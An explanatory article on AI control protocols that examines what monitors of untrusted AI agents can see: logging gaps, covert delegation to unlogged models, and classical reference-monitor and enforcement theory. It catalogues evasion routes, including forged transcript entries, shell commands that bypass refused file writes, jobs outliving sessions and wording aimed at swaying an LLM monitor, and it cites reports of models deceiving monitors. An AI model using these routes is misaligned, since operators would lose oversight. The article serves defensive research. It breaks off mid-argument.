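# The unmonitored-computation assumption in AI control protocols

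## Monitored AI agents and what the monitor is assumed to see

AI control is a branch of AI safety research on how to get useful work out of an AI model that may be working against the people who run it. Researchers design control protocols, which are rules for combining such a model with more trustworthy models and human review so that harm is unlikely even if the model intends it. In many protocols, a second model checks, edits or compares the first model's work. The unmonitored-computation assumption is the premise that nothing important happens outside the work the second model receives.

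The premise is easy to accept for a chatbot, because the operator handles both the question and the answer. It needs more justification once the model can run programs and contact other systems over hours of work.

### Agents, tool calls and records

An agent is an AI model run in a loop that lets it call tools, run code and act over many steps. The model, now nearly always a large language model, only produces text, and the software around it does everything else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the developers' term for this software, "scaffolding", which covers tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and the code that connects them to the model.

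A tool is a function that the agent can call. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) divides tools by their direct impact: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Such a change is called an effect. An agent's tools determine what it can reach, but their names don't always show what that is. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can access a user's Google Drive through a tool made for that purpose, a browser tool with the user's login, or a code-execution tool with the right access token.

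Stein collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and tracked downloads for the 42,498 with usable data. Over those 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Tools for software work accounted for 90% of downloads. Downloads are a proxy for use, since Stein could not observe whether agents called the tools after people installed them.

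A tool call passes through several programs. Under the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for agent tools, a program on the agent's side (the client) requests a list of tools from a server. The list gives each tool's name, description and required input format. When the model writes a request for one of these tools, the client forwards it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The client then adds the result to the text from which the model produces its next step. This repeats until the model stops calling tools.

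All requests and results go through the client, so the client can log them to create a record of the run. Under the specification, servers "must" validate inputs and control access, but clients only "should" log tool use for audit. A developer can therefore build an agent that follows the standard and leaves no log.

Even a careful log records only the request and response for each call, not what the server did in between, which might be a database lookup or a long run of another model. The server's logs alone would not fill this gap, because the protocol keeps no session and the server therefore cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next.

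Cost is another reason records are partial. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, imagine a bank whose agents take on new clients, verifying identities and pulling credit histories. A full log would hold every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange with another agent. They judge that storing and processing all this would be impractically expensive, and add that the data is split among several companies that do not share it. They recommend logging at a chosen level of detail and watching the riskiest deployments most closely, much as network engineers came to sample one packet in a thousand. This is reasonable for catching accidents, which happen regardless of what the log omits, but an agent that might be working against its operators could have reason to act where the log records less.

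A monitor is any program, model or person that reads an agent's activity and can flag, stop or change it. OpenAI runs one over its internal coding agents. In standard deployments, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, this monitor receives the whole conversation history: messages from users and developers, the model's replies, its tool calls and their outputs, and its chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more misbehaviour than reading its actions and outputs alone. But the written reasoning is also text the model produced, and it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

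### Why operators use models they do not fully trust

A capable model is called untrusted when its operators cannot rule out that it is working against them, even if they have no evidence that it is.

The gap comes from the way developers make these systems. They train a model on examples and feedback instead of writing its rules by hand, and, as Bengio and colleagues explain, they cannot fully predict or control its behaviour. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned something that matched the intended goal only during training. Testing before release gives limited assurance, because models now often distinguish a test from real use, and good behaviour in the test may not carry over.

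People inside the leading companies share the doubt. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a dangerously fast-widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. Daily Sabah's summary of the same reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted training to stop. It also mentions reports of advanced internal systems giving deceptive explanations to satisfy human monitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Control protocols exist for this situation, since a company that withholds a model from the public may still use it on its own code and research.

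An operator would use such a model because nothing else available does the job as well. According to Daily Sabah, the work of unreleased models includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for more than a century one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. An operator who insisted on a model they could fully trust would usually have to use a weaker one.

A weaker model can still be used to check a stronger one. A trusted model is one that its operators are confident is not working against them, and it is usually less capable than the model it checks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists among the open research problems how to monitor "untrusted smarter systems" with a combination of humans and "relatively trusted weaker systems". It also points out that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing models,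 meaning whether their goals match their developers' intentions.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) says that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that frontier models have shown something like one in controlled experiments. Control research does not need to settle whether a given agent is working against its operators. According to Google DeepMind's report *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers measure a protocol's usefulness under normal conditions and its safety under the worst-case assumption that the model is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developers' intentions. The report recommends treating the model much as a security team treats an employee who might turn against the company, by giving it its own identity, limiting its access and logging its activity extensively.

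### What the protocols take for granted

The three protocols that matter most here are trusted monitoring, trusted editing and resampling. The survey *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes the first two. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model scores the untrusted model's work for suspicion and sends the most suspicious items to a human for review. In trusted editing, the trusted model rewrites suspicious work before anyone uses it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes resampling, in which the operator has the untrusted model regenerate a suspicious step several times and carries out the least suspicious version.

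All of these operations work only on material the monitor is given. A trusted model cannot score a message it never receives, and comparing five versions of a step does not reveal work done elsewhere. Each protocol therefore assumes that the untrusted model does no relevant work that the monitor cannot see. This assumption combines four separate claims, about the agent's effects, the record, the source of the work and the computing used.

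### Delegation as ordinary practice

An agent's work most commonly spreads beyond the agent through delegation, which means handing part of a task to another model, agent, service or person. Tomašev and colleagues do not normally count a call to a simple subroutine as delegation, and they stress that delegation also passes on authority and responsibility for the result. On this view, an agent is delegating when it asks a second model to write a set of tests, but only using a tool when it runs them. The recipient may be a sub-agent working under the first agent's direction, a peer, a specialist model with little or no agency, or a human.

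Agents delegate for much the same reasons that firms do. A large job can be divided into parts, and another system may do a part more cheaply or better. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from the economics of the firm to describe an agent's options. An agent with a subtask can do it alone, give it to a sub-agent of known ability, or turn to an outside agent, either one with a track record or a newcomer. Each option has its own expected cost and level of confidence.

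Current products already work this way. Casper and Mindermann cite the sub-agents of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an example of the growing use of several agents in one workflow. They also mention OpenClaw, an open-source agent which, with its derivatives, they count among the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Agents of this kind serve different users and increasingly interact with one another. Stein's tool data provide smaller evidence of delegation. Among action tools that were for high-stakes work and had users mainly on one continent, the most used server was one for configuring delegation to AI agents, used chiefly in Asia. Even without a special tool for delegating, an agent that can operate a browser or run code with network access may be able to reach another model in the same indirect way that ChatGPT can reach a Google Drive.

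A monitor therefore cannot treat delegation as a sign of bad intent, because most delegation is what the operator wanted. Banning all delegation would make agents less useful. The problem is covert delegation, which the agent does not disclose and the monitor's record does not show.

### An example: repairing a payments service

Suppose a company's payments service mishandles dates. A customer who subscribes on 31 January should pay again at the end of February, but the code looks for 31 February and skips the charge. The company gives the repair to an agent that runs on an untrusted model and can read files, edit them and run tests. The agent searches the code for date arithmetic, opens the billing module and writes a function that falls back to the last day of a short month. It runs the tests, corrects a mistake with leap years and submits the patch. A trusted model reads the patch together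 with the record of the run and gives it a suspicion score. The patch goes into service if the score is low, but an engineer looks at it first if the score is high.

Tomašev and colleagues classify tasks by several properties, including how easily someone can verify the result and how easily someone can undo it. This task is relatively easy to verify because anyone can run the new function on a list of awkward dates and compare the answers with a calendar, although a patch can also contain lines that no such test would run. The patch is simple to undo until release. After that, the service moves real money on the dates the function returns, and those payments are much harder to reverse than the code change.

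After reading the billing module, the agent might ask another model to write the month-end function. If it does this by starting a sub-agent with a tool the company provides, and the company logs the sub-agent's run too, the record contains the request, the second model's work and the reply, and the trusted model can take all of it into account. If the request goes out by a path the company does not log, the record shows only that the agent read the billing module and then edited it.

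The patch could be identical in both cases. But anyone reading the second record would wrongly conclude that the untrusted model wrote the function itself, using only the material shown there.

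## What exactly the assumption says

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it chooses each one by running its input through many layers of arithmetic. The monitor reads the tokens, but nobody reads the arithmetic as text. The simple version of the assumption, that every computation passes through the monitor, is therefore false of any language model if taken literally.

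*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can run without passing through something readable. Multiplying two numbers or applying a simple function to a single number adds one step. Summing n numbers adds log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a machine can add pairs in parallel. By this count, a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output has a depth of at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These are upper bounds, since a shorter way to compute the same function may exist.

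Opaque serial depth depends on the model's design. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found that across models with public weights, the depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Designs that feed a model's internal states back into it, instead of tokens, could greatly increase the depth. Their version of the measure counts a token as readable because of how training produced it, even if later training has made the text hard to follow.

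A protocol therefore has to rely on a narrower assumption about what crosses the boundary between the agent and everything else. Any one of its four claims can be false while the other three are true, as the payments repair can illustrate.

### The effect claim

The monitor checks every effect before it happens, and an effect that the monitor refuses does not happen.

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, give the most exact version, which they call the Effect Observability Assumption. They begin with a finite list of effect classes. For an agent that tests websites for security flaws, the list is network traffic, file operations and running programs. The assumption is that every real effect of these kinds corresponds to an event on the list, and that the monitor mediates each event before execution. An operator who wants to rely on this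 has to establish three things about the actual system:

- Each effect produces a correctly described event.
- Each event reaches the monitor in time, and cannot go ahead after a refusal.
- The event includes every disclosure of data that the operator has chosen to track.

A correct description can be hard to get. Suppose the rule is that the agent may fetch web pages but not submit forms. A check inside the operating system's kernel can detect that a program has opened an encrypted connection, but not what kind of request the program is sending. The check has to run at a higher software layer, where the request is not yet encrypted.

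An operator can test the claim by listing every path by which the agent could cause an effect, trying a forbidden effect on each, and counting those that get through. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway for tool calls in the kernel of an experimental operating system. It reports a test harness of 59 paths and discloses six system-call paths that remain ungated. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that the access checks sat in individual tools, so when the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the command line. One such gap is enough to refute the claim, but a test that finds none covers only the listed paths.

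Suppose the agent in the payments repair runs a command that copies its new function to the live server, and the monitor reads that command a minute later. The log contains the command, the function and everything the agent had read. It also has the right model name and a full count of the computing. Only the effect claim has failed, but the service may have charged some customers before the monitor read the command.

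### The record claim

The record claim is that the record holds everything needed to judge the effect. A definition that David and colleagues use for monitors makes this precise. They call a property observable if any two runs that look the same to the monitor either both have the property or both lack it. To apply this to records, let R(x) be the record that a run x leaves, and let J(x) be the correct verdict on its effects. The claim is then that, for any two possible runs x and y, if R(x) = R(y), then J(x) = J(y). Two runs with the same record but different correct verdicts would refute it.

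Such a pair is easy to construct for the payments service. In one run, the agent reads on the company's wiki that customers who joined on the 31st should pay on the last day of a short month. In the other, it reads that they should pay on the first day of the next month. The agent writes the same patch both times. If the log keeps the wiki page's address but not its text, and someone has edited the page since, the two records are identical, although the patch is right in one run and wrong in the other. In both runs, the monitor still checks the patch before release, the right model writes it, and the company counts the computing.

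Message contents create the same problem. David and colleagues' event model omits the bytes an agent sends, so two runs can produce the same events even if only one of them leaks a secret.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed records of the agent sessions behind a code change. They note that a signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the record is true or includes every relevant fact. This limitation matters because agents commonly write their own logs. Li and colleagues inserted a forged entry into the saved transcripts of the three coding agents, and all three loaded it as a message from the user when the session resumed.

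Some designs make the claim easier to test. In *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, a single process writes the log and stores each record before releasing anything the record authorises. A single effect with no earlier record would therefore show that the log is incomplete.

The record claim can also stop being true over time. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what the open-source agent OpenClaw leaves on disk. Its session transcripts record messages, tool calls and results in detail. But OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours during clean-up, and it never stores the exact text given to the model as input at each step. The transcripts include only the reasoning that the model's provider sends, which for current Claude and Gemini models is a summary. A monitor watching the run live may have material that an investigator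 will lack two days later, so an operator has to specify when the record must be complete and for whom.

### The source claim

The work came from the named model, with the help listed. Help means any other model, agent, service or person whose output went into the work.

Kainan and Hershman's log format shows what such a listing involves. It has fields for the model that the software requested, the model that answered, and the parent session if another run started this one. All three are optional, so a log can be valid without identifying the source.

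Suppose the company requests one model for the payments repair and the provider, short of capacity, uses another. The record contains the patch and everything needed to judge it, the monitor checks the patch before release, and the token count is right, but the model name is wrong. The name matters because operators trust or distrust particular models, and a finding about one does not carry over to another. The claims can overlap. If the company lets a trusted model's patches skip human review, the correct verdict depends on which model wrote the patch, so a wrong name also makes the record claim false.

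An empty list of helpers can mean that the agent delegated nothing or that the telemetry is missing. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) points out that these two cases look the same when engineers only add a delegation label to ordinary logs. An operator also cannot infer the list from the instructions, because some agents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used sub-agents when the prompt had not asked for them.

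That work studied how agents report their coverage of a body of material, but its design would also serve as a test of the source claim. Across 1,200 runs with six models, the researchers required sub-agents in half the runs and forbade them in the other half, with the same workspaces and otherwise identical prompts. An operator could run a similar experiment and check whether they can tell from the logs alone which runs used sub-agents.

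*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports on another approach, which plants a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words so that someone with the keys can later work out which agent wrote each passage. With groups of four to six agents, the overlap between recovered and true passages was 0.81 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The method can work without logs, but it cannot repair a record that someone has tampered with. Text from a model outside the scheme would carry no signal, which limits the method's use against covert delegation.

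### The resource claim

The assumption is that all the computing used is counted. To test this, an operator has to choose a unit, such as tokens or processor-hours, and a boundary within which the count is supposed to be complete.

Suppose the provider runs the named model 64 times on the request for a month-end function, returns the best attempt, and reports the tokens for that attempt alone. The right model wrote the patch, and the monitor checks the same patch against the same record, but the reported token count is too low by a factor of about 64. An operator who relies on that count will underestimate what the model could have worked out.

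Most counts rely on figures that someone else reports. The log in L3M includes token counts, but the provider supplies them. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A delegates a task to agent B, which passes part of it to agent C. B then sends A a short summary of C's work, with a quality score and a line such as "resources consumed: 5 GPU-hours". A monitors how well B supervises C but never observes C directly, so A has no measurement of its own.

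A budget enforced by the monitor has a different weakness. In the contracts of David and colleagues, the monitor adds the amount each proposed event would use to the total already used, and refuses the event if the new total exceeds the limit. Computing that causes no event adds nothing to the total. If the budget counts program launches, a program that runs for a week uses as much of it as one that runs for a second.

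The operator can test this against independent meters by comparing the log's total with the provider's bill and with the processor time on the company's own machines. Current agents provide little support for this. Li and colleagues searched agents for counterparts to a list of protective and functional mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, and found none for the six mechanisms under resource accounting.

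### Hard cases

The table applies the four claims to a company that checks and logs its agent's tool calls, including those of sub-agents, and meters its own machines and model accounts.

| Case | Effect | Record | Source | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler on a company machine | Yes | If someone can repeat the build and trusts the compiler | Yes | Yes |
| Web search | Yes | If the log keeps the returned text | If no unlisted model wrote the results | No |
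| Sub-agent, transcript kept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sub-agent, transcript discarded | Yes | Only if the result is enough for a verdict | If the parent's log names it | If the token count survives |
| Outside model's answer, pasted in by a user | Yes | Only if the result is enough for a verdict | No | No |
| Outside model's answer, fetched by the agent over an unlogged path | No | No | No | No |
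| Job that runs after the session | If checks continue | If logging continues | If the log names any model the job calls | If metering continues |

A compiler, which turns source code into a program the machine can run, does a lot of work that nobody reads. This rarely causes trouble, because one can usually rebuild the program with the same code, version and settings and compare the results. The exception is a compiler that inserts a back door that appears nowhere in the source code, which Ken Thompson showed was possible four decades ago. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, recalls this as a demonstration that trust in software rests on layers no one inspects. With such a compiler, a monitor could read every line of the agent's code and still be wrong about what the program does.

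A web search is an effect even if the agent is only looking up information, because the query sends text out of the company. Web pages change, so the log should include each page's text as well as its address. A results page may also include an answer that a model wrote, in which case a model helped with the work even though the log lists only a search. The search company does not report its computing. Without a perimeter, the resource claim would fail almost every time an agent used an outside service.

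Sub-agents show that the record claim can fail independently of the others. Gruber and Hilgert found that when an OpenClaw agent starts a sub-agent, the parent's transcript records the task prompt, an identifier for the new session, the token use and a summary of the result. If the sub-agent's own transcript then disappears, the company still knows that the sub-agent existed and how many tokens it used, but not what it read or tried. A smaller problem arises if the transcript is kept. It labels the parent's instructions "user", so a reader without the parent's log could mistake them for a person's. OpenClaw's clean-up can also remove a sub-agent from the session index while leaving its transcript on the disk, where an investigator might find it but a monitor that follows the index would not.

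When an answer comes from an outside model, which claims fail depends on how the answer arrived. If a developer pastes it into the conversation without saying where it came from, the agent has caused no unchecked effect and the text is in the record, but the list of helpers and the count of computation are both wrong. If the agent fetches the answer over an unlogged path, the request is itself an unchecked effect, and it may have carried the billing code out of the company. One such request makes all four claims false and is the clearest case of covert delegation.

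When a job outlives the session, it is unclear when the run ends. In the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, a background task's identifier could refer to a wrapper around the program rather than the program itself. The software could then report that it had stopped the task while the program kept running. Scheduled tasks can also survive into a resumed session. OpenClaw logs its scheduled jobs, but some of them run in separate sessions with their own files, which a monitor that reads only the main transcript would miss.

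### Seeing, judging and staying secure

The four claims concern what the monitor receives, whether it is accurate, and whether it arrives in time, but not how well the monitor judges it. If the trusted model receives the whole patch and a full record but fails to notice that the new function charges some customers twice in leap years, all four claims hold and the harm still happens. An excellent monitor that received only half the run could fail just as badly, but the remedy would be a more complete log rather than a better model.

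Published descriptions of agent systems cover monitoring more than validation of the agents' work. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public artifacts, including 46 research papers; most of the rest were documentation, engineering notes and governance texts. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but only 4 made clear whether whoever validated the work was independent of the agent. The sample was not representative, and companies may have controls that they do not describe. The imbalance may be partly due to the difficulty of validation. Kainan and Hershman note that software can check whether a listed model is approved by comparing two fields, but no such comparison can determine whether a code change meets a requirement written in prose.

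The monitor's own security is a further assumption. An attacker who takes over the server on which the trusted model runs could set every suspicion score to zero, even if the monitor received everything and its model judged it correctly. David and colleagues separate the assumption that the monitor mediates every effect from the assumptions that it works correctly and that nobody has tampered with it. They also say the operator must get the written policy right, because a monitor will permit an attack on the wrong website if the policy lists that website by mistake.

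Poor judgement can be hard to distinguish from compromise when the monitor is a language model. Li and colleagues found that one such monitor, which decided whether to permit an agent's actions, received text that the agent controlled. An agent could try to influence the decision through its wording, without changing the monitor's code.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) removes most of the room for persuasion. The agent must attach a mathematical proof to each tool call, showing that the call respects an agreed contract, and a small program checks the proof before the call runs. Wording doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. But the guarantee also requires the contract's tools to be the agent's only channel to the world, so it depends on the effect claim even if the checker never accepts a bad proof.

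## Complete mediation and what a monitor can enforce

The effect claim is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many needed to write and run their own programs. The existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, and everyone inside held a clearance for the most secret data on it. These defences gave no protection against someone who already had an account. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, called this person the malicious user. An untrusted model is in much the same position, because its operators deliberately give it access to files and tools.

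### Checking every access

Anderson's proposed defence was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and entries such as "read" or "write". The hardware and software that do the checking have to meet three requirements:

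- **Always invoked.** No access happens without a check.
- **Tamper-proof.** No program or person can alter the mechanism.
- **Small enough to verify.** People can analyse and test all of it.

The mechanism must be small because there is no basis for calling the system secure unless someone can establish that the mechanism works in every case. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equates "small enough" with being capable of proof. The checks must also always run. If the operator suspends them for some programs, Anderson counts those programs as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In the payments repair, if the company's build server could put code into service without a check, the company would have to secure and verify the build server as carefully as the monitor itself.

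Anderson's example of failure was the HIS 635, a mainframe running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system is counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too big to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several teams of testers had already broken into it. A similar fault appeared half a century later in the coding agents whose file tool refused a write that the command line then allowed.

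*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made the requirement a general design principle, complete mediation, under which a system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each object, with one door and a guard. "Every access" includes those during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers are most tempted to turn the checks off. They also distrust systems that save time by storing the results of earlier checks. Such a system has to update the stored results whenever someone's permissions change.

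Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. This requirement is narrower than the source claim, because a guard can identify with certainty which agent submitted a patch without being able to identify which model wrote it.

To show that no path goes around the guard, an operator would have to prove that the system prevents all unauthorised use. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one has to show that every possible threat has an answer. Ordinary use provides little evidence, since ordinary users don't try improper paths. The military already employed "tiger teams" to break into its computers, and all the known teams had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that if a team ever failed, the only safe conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown.

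An alternative to preventing breaches is to make sure they leave evidence. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in, but only by damaging the cabinet, which the owner will notice. Saltzer and Schroeder found the approach rare in computing because a clever attacker can undo the damage and any record of it stored on the computer. An operator who plans to review an agent's logs afterwards therefore needs to keep those logs where the agent cannot change them.

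Anderson did not intend the reference monitor to cover the identification of users, the physical security of the machine, the protection of its communication lines or the reliability of its hardware. Anderson also recommended more research on networks, because computers accepted messages from one another on the questionable assumption that the other computer was secure. A malicious user who controlled one of them might therefore compromise them all. An agent that sends part of its work to an outside service raises the same difficulty, because the operator's monitor has no authority over what happens there.

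### Confinement and the programs a program calls

Access checks determine which data a program can reach, but not what it does with that data. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The service can harm the customer by doing the job badly or by leaking the data to its owner. A bad job produces wrong results that the customer can use as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it can pass information only to its caller.

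The payments repair has the same asymmetry. A faulty patch stays in the code, where an engineer can find it next month, but if the agent sends the billing module to an outsider, the company's copy is unchanged.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and someone else can read, such as a file. Legitimate channels have a proper purpose but can also leak data. For example, the service's owner has to see the bill, and the service could encode a few bits of the customer's data in it. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all, and his example was the service's effect on the machine's load. He doubted that anyone could find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

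This makes confinement harder to establish than the effect claim. An operator who checks every network request and file operation can correctly make the effect claim for those classes, but data may still leave through a channel that nobody thought to list as an effect.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. This would work but is impractical, because even a request to the operating system counts as a call. So he proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help others leak it. Applied to agents, the rule covers the whole chain of delegation. A company that blocks its agent from the internet has not confined it if the agent can start a sub-agent with internet access.

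Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance what the service sends through legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could compute the bill from a published price list, and the service could refuse the job if it disagreed. The operating system would then have to make the service keep to those values, perhaps by slowing it down so that its running time reveals nothing. Because this can take a lot of computing resources, he also suggested simply limiting how much information a covert channel can carry and accepting the remaining leakage.

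### Monitors that can only halt a program

Complete mediation ensures that every access reaches the guard. A separate body of theory addresses which rules the guard can enforce.

*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) distinguishes monitors by when they act. A verification monitor only reports that a program has broken a rule. An adaptation monitor responds to the breach, for instance by limiting its effects. An enforcement monitor sits between the program and its surroundings and prevents the breach. A monitor that reads the agent's release command a minute late can raise an alarm or help reverse the release, but it cannot enforce a rule about what goes into service.

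The theory starts with the plainest kind of enforcement. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, described monitors that receive each step just before the program takes it, and either let it happen or end the run. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far. It does not know what the program will do next, or what it might have done in another run. This limits the policies it can enforce in three ways:

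- The policy must judge each run on its own, because the monitor has only one run in front of it.
- If a run is unacceptable at some point, no later step may make it acceptable again. The program could stop at that point, so the monitor cannot let it get there in the hope of a better ending.
- Every violation must show itself after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have a moment to act.

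Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Formally, a policy is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning such that every possible continuation of that beginning also violates the policy. For example, "the agent never writes to the payments database" is a safety property because once the agent has written to the database, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

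Some familiar policies fall outside this class. A policy that every user eventually gets access to a printer is not a safety property, because access could still come after any wait, however long. A ban on information flow is not a safety property either, because whether one value in a run reveals another depends on what the values would have been in other runs. A monitor can enforce such a policy only by enforcing a stricter one that implies it, such as a ban on sending anything at all.

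Schneider represented the monitor as a security automaton, a machine that moves between states as it reads the program's steps. His first example enforces the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read". Reading a file moves it to the state "file read", and any other step leaves it where it is. In the "file read" state, it has a move for every step except sending, so the monitor ends the run if the program tries to send a message.

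This works only if the automaton's inputs match what the program does. Schneider named complete mediation as one way to ensure that the inputs are correct and complete. The monitor must also be isolated from the program and able to stop it. Defining the inputs also takes work, because there may be many ways to send a message, including some "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The rule holds only if the definition of "send" includes them all.

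### Suppressing and inserting actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) compared truncation automata, which can only accept a step or halt the run, with edit automata, which can also suppress a program's action or insert one on its behalf. They judged both kinds of monitor by soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves a run that already obeys the policy unchanged, or at least equivalent.

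Suppose the payments service must issue a receipt immediately after every charge, so a run that ends on a charge violates the policy. A truncation automaton cannot enforce this. If it accepts a charge, the service might crash before issuing the receipt, so the monitor is unsound. If it halts the service at the charge, it cuts off valid runs in which the receipt would have followed, so it is not transparent.

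An edit automaton can withhold the charge until the service produces the receipt, then insert the charge and let the receipt through. If the service never produces the receipt, the automaton doesn't send the charge.

By holding actions back in this way, edit automata can enforce any reasonable policy in a class that Ligatti and colleagues named infinite renewal properties. A reasonable policy must, among other things, accept a run in which nothing happens. An endless run obeys a policy in this class if and only if there are infinitely many points at which everything so far is acceptable. The class includes all safety properties and some other policies, such as the rule about receipts.

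The method assumes that the program can continue while the monitor only pretends to have performed the program's action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) quotes an example from Ligatti and colleagues in which this fails: a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide not to send it. The charge has the same problem if the service needs the bank's confirmation before it can write the receipt. A monitor also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

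### Actions a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider noticed that monitors of his kind cannot enforce some safety properties. A rule that nobody waits more than a given number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but the monitor cannot stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounts for this in the theory by separating controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent by ending the run, from actions it can only observe.

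They illustrate the difference with two rules about time, in which the system reports each passing unit as a "tick". The first rule bans logins for three ticks after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can prevent a login. Only a login can break the rule, so the rule is enforceable. The second rule requires the system to answer every request within three ticks. If three ticks pass after a request with no answer, the run still obeys the rule, but the next tick breaks it. The monitor can observe that tick but can't prevent it, so the rule is not enforceable.

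The general condition for enforcement is that every violation must become irreversible at an action the monitor can control, which is a small change to the definition of a safety property. For policies that a finite-state machine can express, Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide whether enforcement is possible, though the computation may be very large. For some more expressive policy languages, no program can decide this in every case.

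Khoury and Hallé generalise the distinction to four degrees of control:

| Kind of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor add it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before handling a request |
| Observable | No | No | A clock tick |

Here, a monitor can add a "controllable" action as well as suppress it, whereas for Basin and colleagues the term covers only suppression. The earlier theories are special cases in which every action is suppressible (Schneider), every action is controllable (Ligatti and colleagues), or actions can be suppressible or observable (Basin and colleagues).

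In these terms, the effect claim requires every effect on the operator's list to be either controllable or suppressible. Even with a perfect live feed of an agent's actions, an operator might have only observable effects. An effect's category also depends on how the system is designed. For example, a code release is suppressible if the payments service accepts code only from the monitor, but merely observable if the agent can copy files to the live server and the monitor receives a record of it afterwards.

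All four kinds of action reach the monitor because Basin and colleagues explicitly assume in their model that an observer can see every action. Covert delegation would add a fifth row to the table, for actions that the monitor can neither block nor see.

### Runs that look the same to the monitor

With such a row, one can prove that some policies are unenforceable however capable the monitor is. Write a run as the list of its events in order, and let P(x) be the list that remains after deleting from run x every event that does not reach the monitor. The argument then goes as follows:

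1. A monitor bases each decision on the events it has received so far.
2. Suppose a safe run s and a harmful run u satisfy P(s) = P(u).
3. Then, at each visible event, the monitor has received the same list in both runs.
4. It therefore makes the same decision in both. If it decides partly by chance, it makes each decision with the same probability in both.

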